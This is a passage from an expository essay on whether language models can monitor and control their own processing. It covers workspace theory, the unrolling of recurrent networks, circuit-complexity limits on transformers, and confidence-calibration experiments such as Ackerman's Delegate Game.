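Neither mechanism needs a return path. In a transformer, a later layer could compare two results from earlier layers, much like the unit that subtracted one score from another. The history of the concept of metacognition also counts against requiring a loop. According to Yoshizawa and Mogi, Nelson and Narens's model drew on the logician Alfred Tarski's solution to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Tarski discussed the truth of sentences in one language only from a second, higher language. The meta-level likewise represents the level below it and doesn't have to represent itself.

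A return path would be more useful for control, because without one a layer can influence only the layers after it. An experiment in the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache shows how much control is possible when processing runs in one direction. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country this implied or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France almost as well as before, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing it from late layers made "France" a less likely answer under both instructions. Claude apparently needed the early representation to hold back the obvious answer. It was controlling its own response, but using a representation of France rather than an assessment of its own performance.

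One way to get a monitor is to train a network specifically for that job. A second network can learn to predict a first one's performance from a record of its successes and failures, without having to send any signal back to it. But networks also learn representations that nobody set as a target. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model trained only on chess games written as lists of moves. Inside it, a researcher found an encoding of the whole board and an estimate of the opponent's playing strength, both of which help to predict the next move. A monitor could form in the same way if it improved prediction enough.

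Self-monitoring may not improve prediction much. When a model learns to predict moves in games between people, the players' weaknesses affect the next move, but the model's own weaknesses don't. The model can also learn to give sensible probabilities without a separate part that assesses its reliability. This makes it plausible that training on text alone produces little self-monitoring. But that is a prediction about the results of training, and it doesn't follow from the structure of the network. It also leaves open what happens when a model is later rewarded for its own answers, because then its own weaknesses affect the outcome.

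### What Dehaene and Naccache concede

Dehaene's view of machines has changed since 2017, when he and his co-authors hoped that engineers would transfer insights from the brain's architecture into computer algorithms. In the 2026 commentary, he and Naccache accept that Claude's J-space is analogous to the brain's workspace and meets the C1 condition. They stress that the initial architecture did not separate specialised modules from a workspace, and that training did not explicitly promote such a division. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution that brains and machines both arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results. They therefore accept that training can produce a structure for global availability that other researchers have built in by hand.

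They are more cautious about C2, which the base model seems to them to lack. In the post-trained model they see preliminary signs of it, such as reflecting on its own honesty and detecting that someone is testing its ethics. They recommended looking in the J-space for confidence, error detection and the limits of the model's knowledge. Anthropic's researchers then found words of failure there in the thought-suppression experiment, but these cover only part of that list. If the signs of C2 in the post-trained model are real, they count as much against the built-in view as against the scale view, because post-training added no monitoring component to the network.

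The commentary's main concession to the built-in view concerns recurrence, activity that feeds back into the circuits that produced it. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus deeper in the brain, sustain the human workspace and keep the brain active even when a person is resting. Dehaene and Naccache find that transformers largely lack this autonomous activity and only react to input. They write that, at first sight, language models lack the "strange loop" that could let a system model its own processes and gradually develop a self.

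They then give two reasons why the difference may be smaller than it looks. One is layer depth. The J-space extends over many layers, and each layer works on what the previous ones produced, as in step-by-step mental arithmetic. A sequence of layers could therefore play the role of a sequence of moments in the brain, and several researchers have argued that a stack of layers is equivalent to a recurrent network. Depth would then let a monitor work on earlier results, but it wouldn't by itself create the monitor.

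The other is the token loop, which connects the current contents of the J-space with what the model has already written and will write next. When the researchers asked the model to talk to itself, it produced a stream of words that Dehaene and Naccache compare to mind-wandering. Removing the J-space disrupted this stream.

People disagree about how much information the token loop can carry. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2023 interview, one participant suggested that the loop made transformers behave like recurrent networks. Another replied that it carried little information and was more like writing down one's thoughts and rereading them. A third thought a model could reconstruct most of what it had worked out before, since it still had nearly all the same text. The loop's narrowness could matter a great deal for self-monitoring.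 A model that chose "Paris" with a probability of 55% writes the same word as one that chose it with 99%, so the text doesn't record the doubt. Attention can recover some of that information from the earlier token's activations, but only higher layers can use it.

The brain also uses its loops to hold information over a delay, but a transformer may not need loops for this. At the neuroscientists' suggestion, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test with sequences in which the first word determined the last. A sequence that began with "violin", for instance, always ended with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. The intact model could predict the last word despite a long gap, presumably because attention still had access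 to the earlier words.

Claude also has no body, and it forms no lasting memory of a conversation because its connections don't change as a result of it. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that it probably lacks any sense of being a continuous self. This is a serious obstacle to Hofstadter's strange loop, which is supposed to develop over time. It is much less of an obstacle to metacognition, because a system can notice and correct a mistake within a single answer even if it remembers nothing afterwards.

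## Whether a stack of layers can do the work of a loop

Dehaene and Naccache suggested that a sequence of layers could play the role of a sequence of moments in the brain. If they are right, people who think self-reference must be built in can no longer argue that a network needs a return path to monitor itself. Mathematical results mostly support the suggestion, but they also show that there are limits to what a stack of fixed depth can do.

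### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a state h and updates it at every step, using the previous state and the new input:

h(t) = f(W · h(t−1) + U · x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, f is a fixed function, and W and U are the connection strengths, which stay the same at every step. The network has a loop because it uses h(t−1) to compute h(t).

A simple example is a network with one unit, where W is 0.5, U is 1 and f returns its input unchanged. It starts at 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1. Its state becomes 1, then 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25. Unrolling the network gives each step its own unit, with a connection of strength 0.5 from each unit to the next. The three units compute 1, 0.5 and 1.25, the same states in the same order, though signals only move forward. In the same way, T steps of any recurrent network become T layers that share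 their weights, meaning that they have the same connection strengths.

Unrolling a recurrent network preserves its monitoring and control. Suppose at step 5 the network checks the result it stored at step 3, rates it as doubtful, and repeats the operation at step 6. In the unrolled network, layer 5 checks the result of layer 3, and layer 6 contains another copy of the operation. So a computation doesn't need a return path if its number of steps is known in advance.

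But unrolling a thousand steps of a loop takes a thousand layers, and the unrolled network has to stop there, while the original could keep going. A standard transformer also gives each layer its own weights, so it would have to learn a useful check again at every depth where it needs one. Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, avoid that duplication.

### The unfolding argument

Unrolling is also central to a dispute about consciousness. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of integrated information theory, points out that a feedforward network can approximate the input-output behaviour of any network with feedback, as long as the computation ends within a set number of steps. The feedforward version usually needs many more units. The theory bases consciousness on how the parts of a system affect one another, measured by a quantity called Φ, which is zero for a purely feedforward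 network. Under the theory, two networks could therefore behave identically even though only one of them is conscious.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection, the unfolding argument. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system produces the same reports and behaviour. A theory that ties consciousness to causal structure treats the two systems differently, but no experiment based on reports or behaviour could show that it is right to. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or unscientific. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) traces the problem to the fact that the physical process a theory calls conscious is not necessarily correlated with a particular input-output behaviour.

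Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that the argument assumes a kind of behaviourism, and that researchers may also use their own experience as evidence. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered that first-person experience cannot rescue the theories, because an unfolded copy of a researcher would describe her experience in the same words. Marius Usher argued that the equivalence holds only for fixed mappings from input to output, not for the timing of a network's activity or its response to damage. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued that the difficulty extends to any theory whose predictions can change while a subject's reports stay the same.

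Whether a system has metacognition depends on how it produces its outputs. A huge table listing an answer and a confidence for every possible question could match the outputs of a network that monitors itself, but the table would not monitor anything, because no confidence in it depends on how the answer came about. The unrolled network shares more than outputs with the original. Its layer 5 responds to the result of layer 3, and a researcher could confirm this by altering that result and seeing whether layer 5's assessment changed.

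The two networks still differ physically. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) counts a deep feedforward imitation of a recurrent network as the same algorithm with a different causal structure, because information in the imitation flows only one way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites an example of three systems that compute the same function and have the same overall dynamics but differ in causal structure and Φ. Such differences may matter for experience, but they don't matter for metacognition defined as monitoring and control. Metacognition in this sense requires an assessment to depend on the processing it assesses, but the signal doesn't have to travel in a loop.

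### What one forward pass cannot do

Unrolling uses one layer per step, but a transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten words or ten thousand. Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when depth is fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The weaker class AC⁰ has the same limits but allows only AND, OR and NOT gates.

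Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores its numbers with about log n bits for an input of n tokens. A small circuit of fixed depth can imitate each layer, so a fixed number of layers also gives a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than is practical. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers whose width (the count of numbers stored for each token) grows as a power of n can solve every problem in TC⁰, but still nothing outside it.

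Keeping track of a long series of shuffles seems to need more depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on several tasks of this kind. In the hardest, the network reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and has to give their combined effect, which is one of 60 possibilities. Most networks had four layers, and the series ranged from 8 to 128 rearrangements. Networks that learned to write down the running result after each step were right at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Networks that had to answer directly succeeded only on short series, and those with more layers handled longer ones.

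Depth helps because a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for 8 rearrangements and ten for 1,024. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can handle all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a transformer can also determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. For regular languages, the depth predicted by the theory was close to the depth that transformers needed to learn the task in practice.

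The token loop is the other way to gain depth. He and colleagues explain that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, whereas each token the model writes and reads back adds another pass. The number of written tokens has to grow with the problem's size, n. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that about log n tokens leave a transformer within TC⁰. With polynomially many tokens, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the tokens, it can run any program.

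Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also depend on their written reasoning. When He and colleagues erased it, the models' accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy of a fixed-depth circuit on these problems, so the drop doesn't prove that a single pass could never solve them.

All these limits apply as inputs grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a real transformer might easily solve the same problems on short inputs. Checking one answer usually takes a few steps, so the limits are a much stronger argument against monitoring a long computation in one pass than against monitoring in general.

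### Which limits are proved

A forward pass provably stays within TC⁰, but for most problems of interest, showing that they lie outside TC⁰ requires assuming a conjecture. The table also uses the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with circuit depth that grows as log n.

| Claim about a transformer of fixed depth, on long enough inputs | What it depends on |
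|---|---|
| With about log n bits of precision, one pass stays within TC⁰ | Proved |
| With a fixed number of bits, one pass cannot compute a majority vote | Proved |
| One pass cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| One pass cannot solve systems of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| One pass cannot tell whether a logical formula is satisfiable | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

The third row applies to the shuffling experiment. He and colleagues say that no fixed-depth circuit can do better than guessing on long series, but this can be true only if TC⁰ differs from NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation between constant-depth and log-depth circuits as widely believed but unproved.

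One bound on decoders, the type of transformer used in chatbots, does not depend on such a conjecture. Suppose the input describes L functions, and the model has to apply them in order, each to the result of the one before. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a proof that a decoder with L layers can do this only if its width grows as a power of the input's length. Having too few layers can therefore limit what a decoder can do, though making it much wider may compensate.

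In October 2026, AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory, but none of the separations in the table. They refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time, but that result concerns time rather than depth. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's release of 372 results did not include a proof that P differs from NP. In November, *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still listed the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as an open problem. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that researchers cannot yet prove that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the input. Chukhin also describes new lower bounds for fixed-depth circuits, but these circuits have no majority gates, so the bounds don't carry over to TC⁰.

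The October results did weaken the case for a different limit on transformers. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) describes proofs that the time needed to compute attention must grow with the square of the input's length. Some of these proofs assume the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis, that no method of finding an orthogonal pair in lists of vectors is much faster than trying every pair. According to Chukhin, the hypothesis is still open but is no longer supported by a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

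### An answer, a confidence and a judgement of the confidence

A supporter of the built-in view might accept that one layer can check another but still doubt that a stack can make judgements about its own judgements. Suppose a network multiplies 47 by 38 and gets 1,786. It can test this by casting out nines, which means adding up each number's digits until one digit is left. Both 47 and 38 give 11 and then 2, so the product should give 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of 1,786 add up to 22 and then 4, so the answer passes. A wrong answer of 1,796 would have given 5 and failed the test.

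The network now needs a confidence in its answer. Say that it gets 80% of such problems right, and that one wrong answer in nine passes the test by luck. After a pass, the probability that the answer is right is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 1/9) ≈ 97%

A third judgement concerns how reliable these confidences are. Casting out nines never catches swapped digits, because 1,876 has the same digits as 1,786. If half of the network's mistakes are swaps, then five wrong answers in nine pass the test, and the correct figure is

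0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 5/9) ≈ 88%

So when the network is 97% confident, it should be 88% confident.

The layers that run the test must come after those that compute the product, because the question "47 × 38" doesn't show which slip the network will make. The third judgement needs no extra layer if swaps make up the same share of mistakes in every problem, because training can adjust the network to output 88% instead of 97% after a pass. Training could build a fourth judgement, about how good the 88% is, into the connections in the same way. In general, if c = g(s) turns an internal signal s into a confidence and r = k(c) corrects it, then r = k(g(s)) is a single function of s, which one stage might learn directly. The network's outputs would not show whether it had assessed its own confidence or merely learned to give a better one.

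The network does need a further step when the correction depends on something that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose the prompt lists fifty earlier problems, with the network's confidence on each and whether it was right. To use this record, the network has to work out its confidence in the current answer, find the earlier cases where its confidence was similar, and check how often it was right. It can't begin the search until it has the confidence. If the answer takes 20 layers and each later judgement takes five, a network with 34 layers has room for two such judgements. To make more, it could write its confidence down and assess it in the next pass.

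Collapsing the judgements into one number can also lose information that is useful for control. A network might be 60% confident because it was right in 600 of 1,000 similar cases, or in 3 of 5. One more success leaves the first figure at about 60% (601/1,001) but raises the second to 67% (4/6). A network that kept only "60%" could not calculate how much to learn from the new case, or whether looking for more evidence was worthwhile.

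A long series of nested functions may always need a matching number of steps. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) calls this a plausible but unproven conjecture for functions in general. Shuffles are a partial exception, since combining them in pairs takes far fewer rounds than there are shuffles. Whether or not the conjecture holds, Nelson and Narens's loop of monitoring and control needs only one assessment of one process, and a stack with a few spare layers has room for that.

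### Programs that obtain their own description

A stricter version of the built-in view would require a network to have a description of itself, not just a reading of one intermediate result. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a computer program can have a description of itself without special equipment, such as a part that inspects the rest from outside.

The simplest illustration is a program that prints its own source code. Hofstadter named such programs quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. An English version is:

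Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line exactly, because the same words serve once as an instruction and once as text to copy.

Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to any task a computer can carry out. Let Q be a task that takes the text of a program p and an input x. The theorem says that there is a program e for which

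e(x) = Q(e, x)

In other words, e does the task on its own text, although nobody supplies that text as an input. To build e, let D(p) be the program that runs p with p's own text as its first input, so that D(p) on input x gives p(p, x). Writing out D(p) is a mechanical job. Next, let R be the program R(p, x) = Q(D(p), x), and let e be D(R). Then

e(x) = R(R, x) = Q(D(R), x) = Q(e, x)

If Q returns the text it receives, e is a quine. If Q counts characters, e outputs its own length. If Q runs p for a hundred steps and examines the result, e examines its own behaviour by simulating itself.

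This refutes the claim that self-reference requires special hardware, and it fits Aaronson's comparison of language models to general-purpose computers. It has less bearing on metacognition, because a program's text is the same on every run, whereas the chance that it has just made a mistake can differ from run to run. A program can find its state after a hundred steps by simulating a copy of itself, but the simulation takes more steps. Even with its own description, a program can't always predict what it will do. If Q runs p on x and returns the opposite of p's yes-or-no answer, then e would have to return the opposite of its own answer, so it can never finish.

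The theorem also applies to general-purpose programs, which an idealised transformer can run with an unlimited token loop but not in a single forward pass. Checking a product by its digits, however, requires no self-description.

### From possible to learned

Kleene's proof gives a method for writing a program, and unrolling gives one for wiring a network, but both rely on someone who already knows the goal to choose every part. Training instead starts from random connection strengths and makes many small changes that reduce the network's errors. Even if some setting of the connections would give a transformer an excellent monitor, training might never reach it, or might arrive at a simpler solution that predicts text equally well.

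Theory offers little guidance about which solution training will find in a large model. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) notes that earlier work on how transformers learn synthetic tasks covered only networks with one or two layers. What a transformer learns also depends on its training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that rewarding a transformer solely for its final outcomes can lead it to reason, but only with the right data.

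Training did find solutions close to the theoretical minimum depth for regular languages, but the researchers trained the networks specifically on that task. Next-word prediction doesn't train self-monitoring directly.

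## What confidence tests show about self-monitoring

Training might still produce self-monitoring as a by-product. Most experiments test for this by checking whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Ackerman traces this research back at least to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The early work compared the probabilities that models assigned to their answers on multiple-choice tests with how often those answers were correct. Ackerman regards a match between the two as a rudimentary, implicit kind of self-knowledge. Later researchers asked whether models can also state their confidence or act on it.

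### A perfectly calibrated model that knows nothing about its errors

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

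Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and assigns 80% confidence to each answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But these confidence scores don't help a user tell which 20 answers are wrong.

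This model lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure is the type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. "Type 2" refers to a judgment about one's own answer, and "type 1" to the answer itself. Because the model always says "80%", every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

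A second model also gets 80 questions right. It assigns 90% confidence to 72 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones, and 60% to the other 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its 90% answers are right 90% of the time, but its 60% answers are right only 40% of the time. Its ECE is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is worse than the first model's. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 54% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6) and 42% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. If the model withheld its 60% answers, 90% of the rest would be right. The first model could only withhold answers at random, so its accuracy would stay at 80%.

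### What the M-ratio adds

A model's AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task, because strong evidence makes it easier both to answer correctly and to tell when an answer is correct. Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for this.

Suppose a model has to say whether film reviews are positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive reviews positive, but also 16% of the negative ones. Its sensitivity to the difference is

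d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, the model's d' is about 2. A model that could not tell the reviews apart would have a d' of 0.

Now imagine an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its decisions. Under the theory's standard assumptions, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 that says "sure" on 59% of its right answers will say it on only 14% of its wrong ones. Suppose the model says "sure" on 59% of its right answers but also on 36% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce this pattern if its d' were only 1. That figure is the model's meta-d', and dividing it by d' gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

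M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = 1 / 2 = 0.5

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains the ratio as how much of the available information went into the confidence judgment, with 1 meaning all of it. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information that did not affect the answer, as when a quiz player realises her mistake just after pressing the buzzer.

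The correction may be incomplete. Researchers long believed that the M-ratio did not depend on a person's task skill or general level of confidence, but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* points out that recent work has challenged this.

### Three sources of confidence

All of these measures require a confidence for every answer, and there are three ways to get one. The first is to use the model's token probabilities. The second is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If a model names Canberra in seven out of ten attempts, its confidence in Canberra is 70%. Ackerman used this method for three Claude models that did not provide token probabilities. Sampling results depend on the model's temperature setting. The third is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

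Only the third method requires the model to assess anything. With the other two, a researcher reads the probabilities or counts the answers, so a high AUROC, like a successful probe, may mean only that the researcher can monitor the model.

M-ratios seem to vary a great deal with the method used to measure confidence. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives ranges of about 0.85 to 1.05 for studies that used token probabilities and about 0.62 to 0.92 for those that used stated numbers, but no range for repeated sampling. The first range comes from open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters answering short questions, while the second includes much larger models on other tasks, so the gap may not mean that models lose information when they put their confidence into words.

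The ratios themselves may also be misleading. The survey credits the higher range to Wang and colleagues, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a very similar study, which used token probabilities from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cacioli first reported M-ratios but dropped them in a later version. The ratio requires a choice between two options, and an open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer one. Researchers can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but then they calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio comes out close to 1 however good the model's confidence is. A range of 0.85 to 1.05 is about what this mistake would produce. Wang and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions into two-way choices, so their results may not share the problem.

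Cacioli's replacement is the percentage by which knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On one set of trivia questions, it ranged from 15% to 30%, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Keeping only the half of one Llama 3 model's answers with the highest confidence raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. The same filter raised accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2, whose confidence was the least informative.

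Cacioli corrected a scoring error in a further revision in July 2026. The automatic scorer often rejected right answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, and had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. Before the correction, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. This pattern disappeared after the correction. Liu and colleagues cite the version with the M-ratios, so their survey still includes model comparisons that Cacioli has since withdrawn.

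### Numbers that models like to say

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied the confidence that six models stated on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models nearly always gave one of a few round numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

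Dai and Wang then changed the scale. The models' accuracy hardly moved, but the measured quality of their confidence did. These are the M-ratios for four of the models:

| Model | 0 to 100 | 0 to 20 | 3 to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The scale from 3 to 38 also produced many invalid responses. Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time. People's ratings depend on the scale too, but they tend to do best with five to seven categories rather than 21. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour numbers that were common in their training text. If so, a low M-ratio may reflect this preference as much as poor monitoring, and the same model could appear better or worse at self-monitoring depending on the rating scale.

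Dai and Wang's exact figures may be unreliable. They also derive d' from the confidence scores, so Cacioli's objection may apply to their ratios. Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it gave a confidence of 100 and on 78% of all questions, so roughly 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones must have received the top score. With so many ties, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6 even if its lower scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet the paper reports 0.79. The preference for round numbers does not depend on these calculations.

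### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's experiments don't rely on models stating their confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model can either answer each of a series of hard questions or pass it to a teammate. The team tries to get as many right as possible. Before the game starts, the prompt shows the model a set of earlier questions and how well the teammate did on them.

Self-knowledge raises the team's expected score in this game. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions and its teammate gets 60% right. If the model passes 50 questions at random, the team can expect 25 + 30 = 55 correct answers. If it passes exactly the 50 it can't answer, and the teammate finds them no harder than the rest, the team can expect 50 + 30 = 80.

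Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024. He used 447 multiple-choice science questions and 500 short factual ones. He also made a version of each set in the other format, to separate the effect of the subject from that of the answer format. Each model first answered every question without a teammate, to establish which ones it could get right.

A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard for anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the partial correlation between the model's decision to answer and whether it had been right in the first test. This is the correlation that remains after removing what the control variables explain, and its maximum is 1.

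Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, but few did on all four sets of questions, and the highest correlation was 0.3. Newer models generally did better. A correlation of 0.3 is weak. Its square is 0.09, so whether the model had been right accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in its decisions.

This test is strict because a model that is sure of a wrong answer and keeps the question loses a point for self-knowledge, even though it acted on its confidence. So Ackerman also used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is low if one option has 97% and highest if all four have 25%. Most models that provided probabilities were more likely to pass on questions where their entropy had been high in the first test, and the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

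The model cannot read its token probabilities while deciding what to do, because its last layer produces them. Ackerman's explanation is that an earlier signal feeds both the probabilities and the decision. That would be monitoring and control, since something about the model's own state would have affected what it did. But no list of control variables is complete. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that shortcuts can affect such measurements whether or not a model is aware of what it knows. The correlation also does not prove privileged access, since an outsider might find cues in the questions that Ackerman didn't measure.

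An interim report on the same project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, shows how a model can monitor its own knowledge well but control its answering poorly. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed too many questions to their teammate, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handed over too few. The pattern was much the same when the models had no teammate and could skip questions instead, so it wasn't caused by misjudging the teammate. A model like Grok 3 could have a good sense of which answers are doubtful and still set its threshold for answering too high. Eight of 11 models beat their original accuracy by delegating on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on the short factual questions. When the researchers instead measured how well each decision matched what the model knew, most models scored above zero on all four question sets, which the team's scores alone would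 not have shown.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question that it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that its answer was incorrect and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

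Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt's wording has changed. A control condition therefore tells the model that its first response was lost and asks it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the control condition and 50% in the game. The increase is 30 points out of a possible 80, so the model's score is 37.5%.

Several recent models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control condition, though the effect was modest. They might have done this without anticipating anything, for example by guessing at random or picking an implausible option. The interim report tested these explanations. Nearly all the models did better than chance in the game on questions they had first got wrong, so they were not guessing. The four models that provided probabilities were not picking implausible options either, because when they changed an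 answer, they moved to their original second choice between 44% and 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three options.

A third possibility is that a model adds randomness to its choice, which would also push it towards its second choice. This would raise entropy during the game, as happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. But entropy fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Ackerman concludes that none of the alternatives he tested explains the GPT models' results.

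Even success would require little self-representation. A network that scores four options could lower the top score and then choose whichever option now scores highest. This would be real control over its own response, like Claude's ability to hold back "France" when asked for a different country. But the network would only need to represent the options and their scores, not its own earlier choice.

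### Models that don't know which model they are

Knowing whether a particular answer is right is different from knowing how capable one is in general. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reported a quick experiment with the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Variengien removed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name, and asked "Which AI model do you think you are?" The models could make several guesses and give each a probability. They identified with the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but didn't know their version or whether they were among that family's larger or smaller models.

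The models were also poor judges of their own ability. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar answers. Recent models generally guessed too low.

A model's failure to know its own name is weak evidence about whether it monitors itself. A person with amnesia may forget her name and still notice that she has lost track of a sentence. A model can't learn its name from text written before its developer chose one. The low estimates have a similar explanation. Variengien suggests that models base their picture of themselves on descriptions of earlier AI systems in their training text, rather than on their own record of solving hard tasks during training.

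In a more direct test of monitoring, Variengien gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. The changes came mostly when a model worked out where its training data ended and inferred that it must have been released after that date. An outsider could have worked this out too. The models made little use of the chance to observe their own performance, although a brief experiment can't show whether better instructions would have helped.

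So a model's confidence can partly indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong, even when that confidence is far too high or too low overall. Cacioli's results fit this, since they concern differences between answers. A model whose confidence is too low by the same amount on every question would be poorly calibrated but could still have an AUROC close to 1.

### Why good confidence can be first-order

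Cacioli counts any internal signal that separates right from wrong answers as monitoring, whether or not a separate second-order system produces it. By that definition, a simple spam filter monitors itself if it assigns 99% confidence to messages it classifies correctly and 55% to those it gets wrong. Yet the filter has only measured how much each message looks like spam. If nothing in the filter responds to the difference between 99% and 55%, it also lacks control, the other half of metacognition.

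The Delegate Game is harder to pass because the model has to use the signal. Its results are correlations, but Kumaran and colleagues found that steering a model towards low confidence made it abstain more, which supports the idea that confidence drives such decisions. However, a model that has this information may not act on it. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a model's activations predicted its success, but the model often failed to adapt its behaviour.

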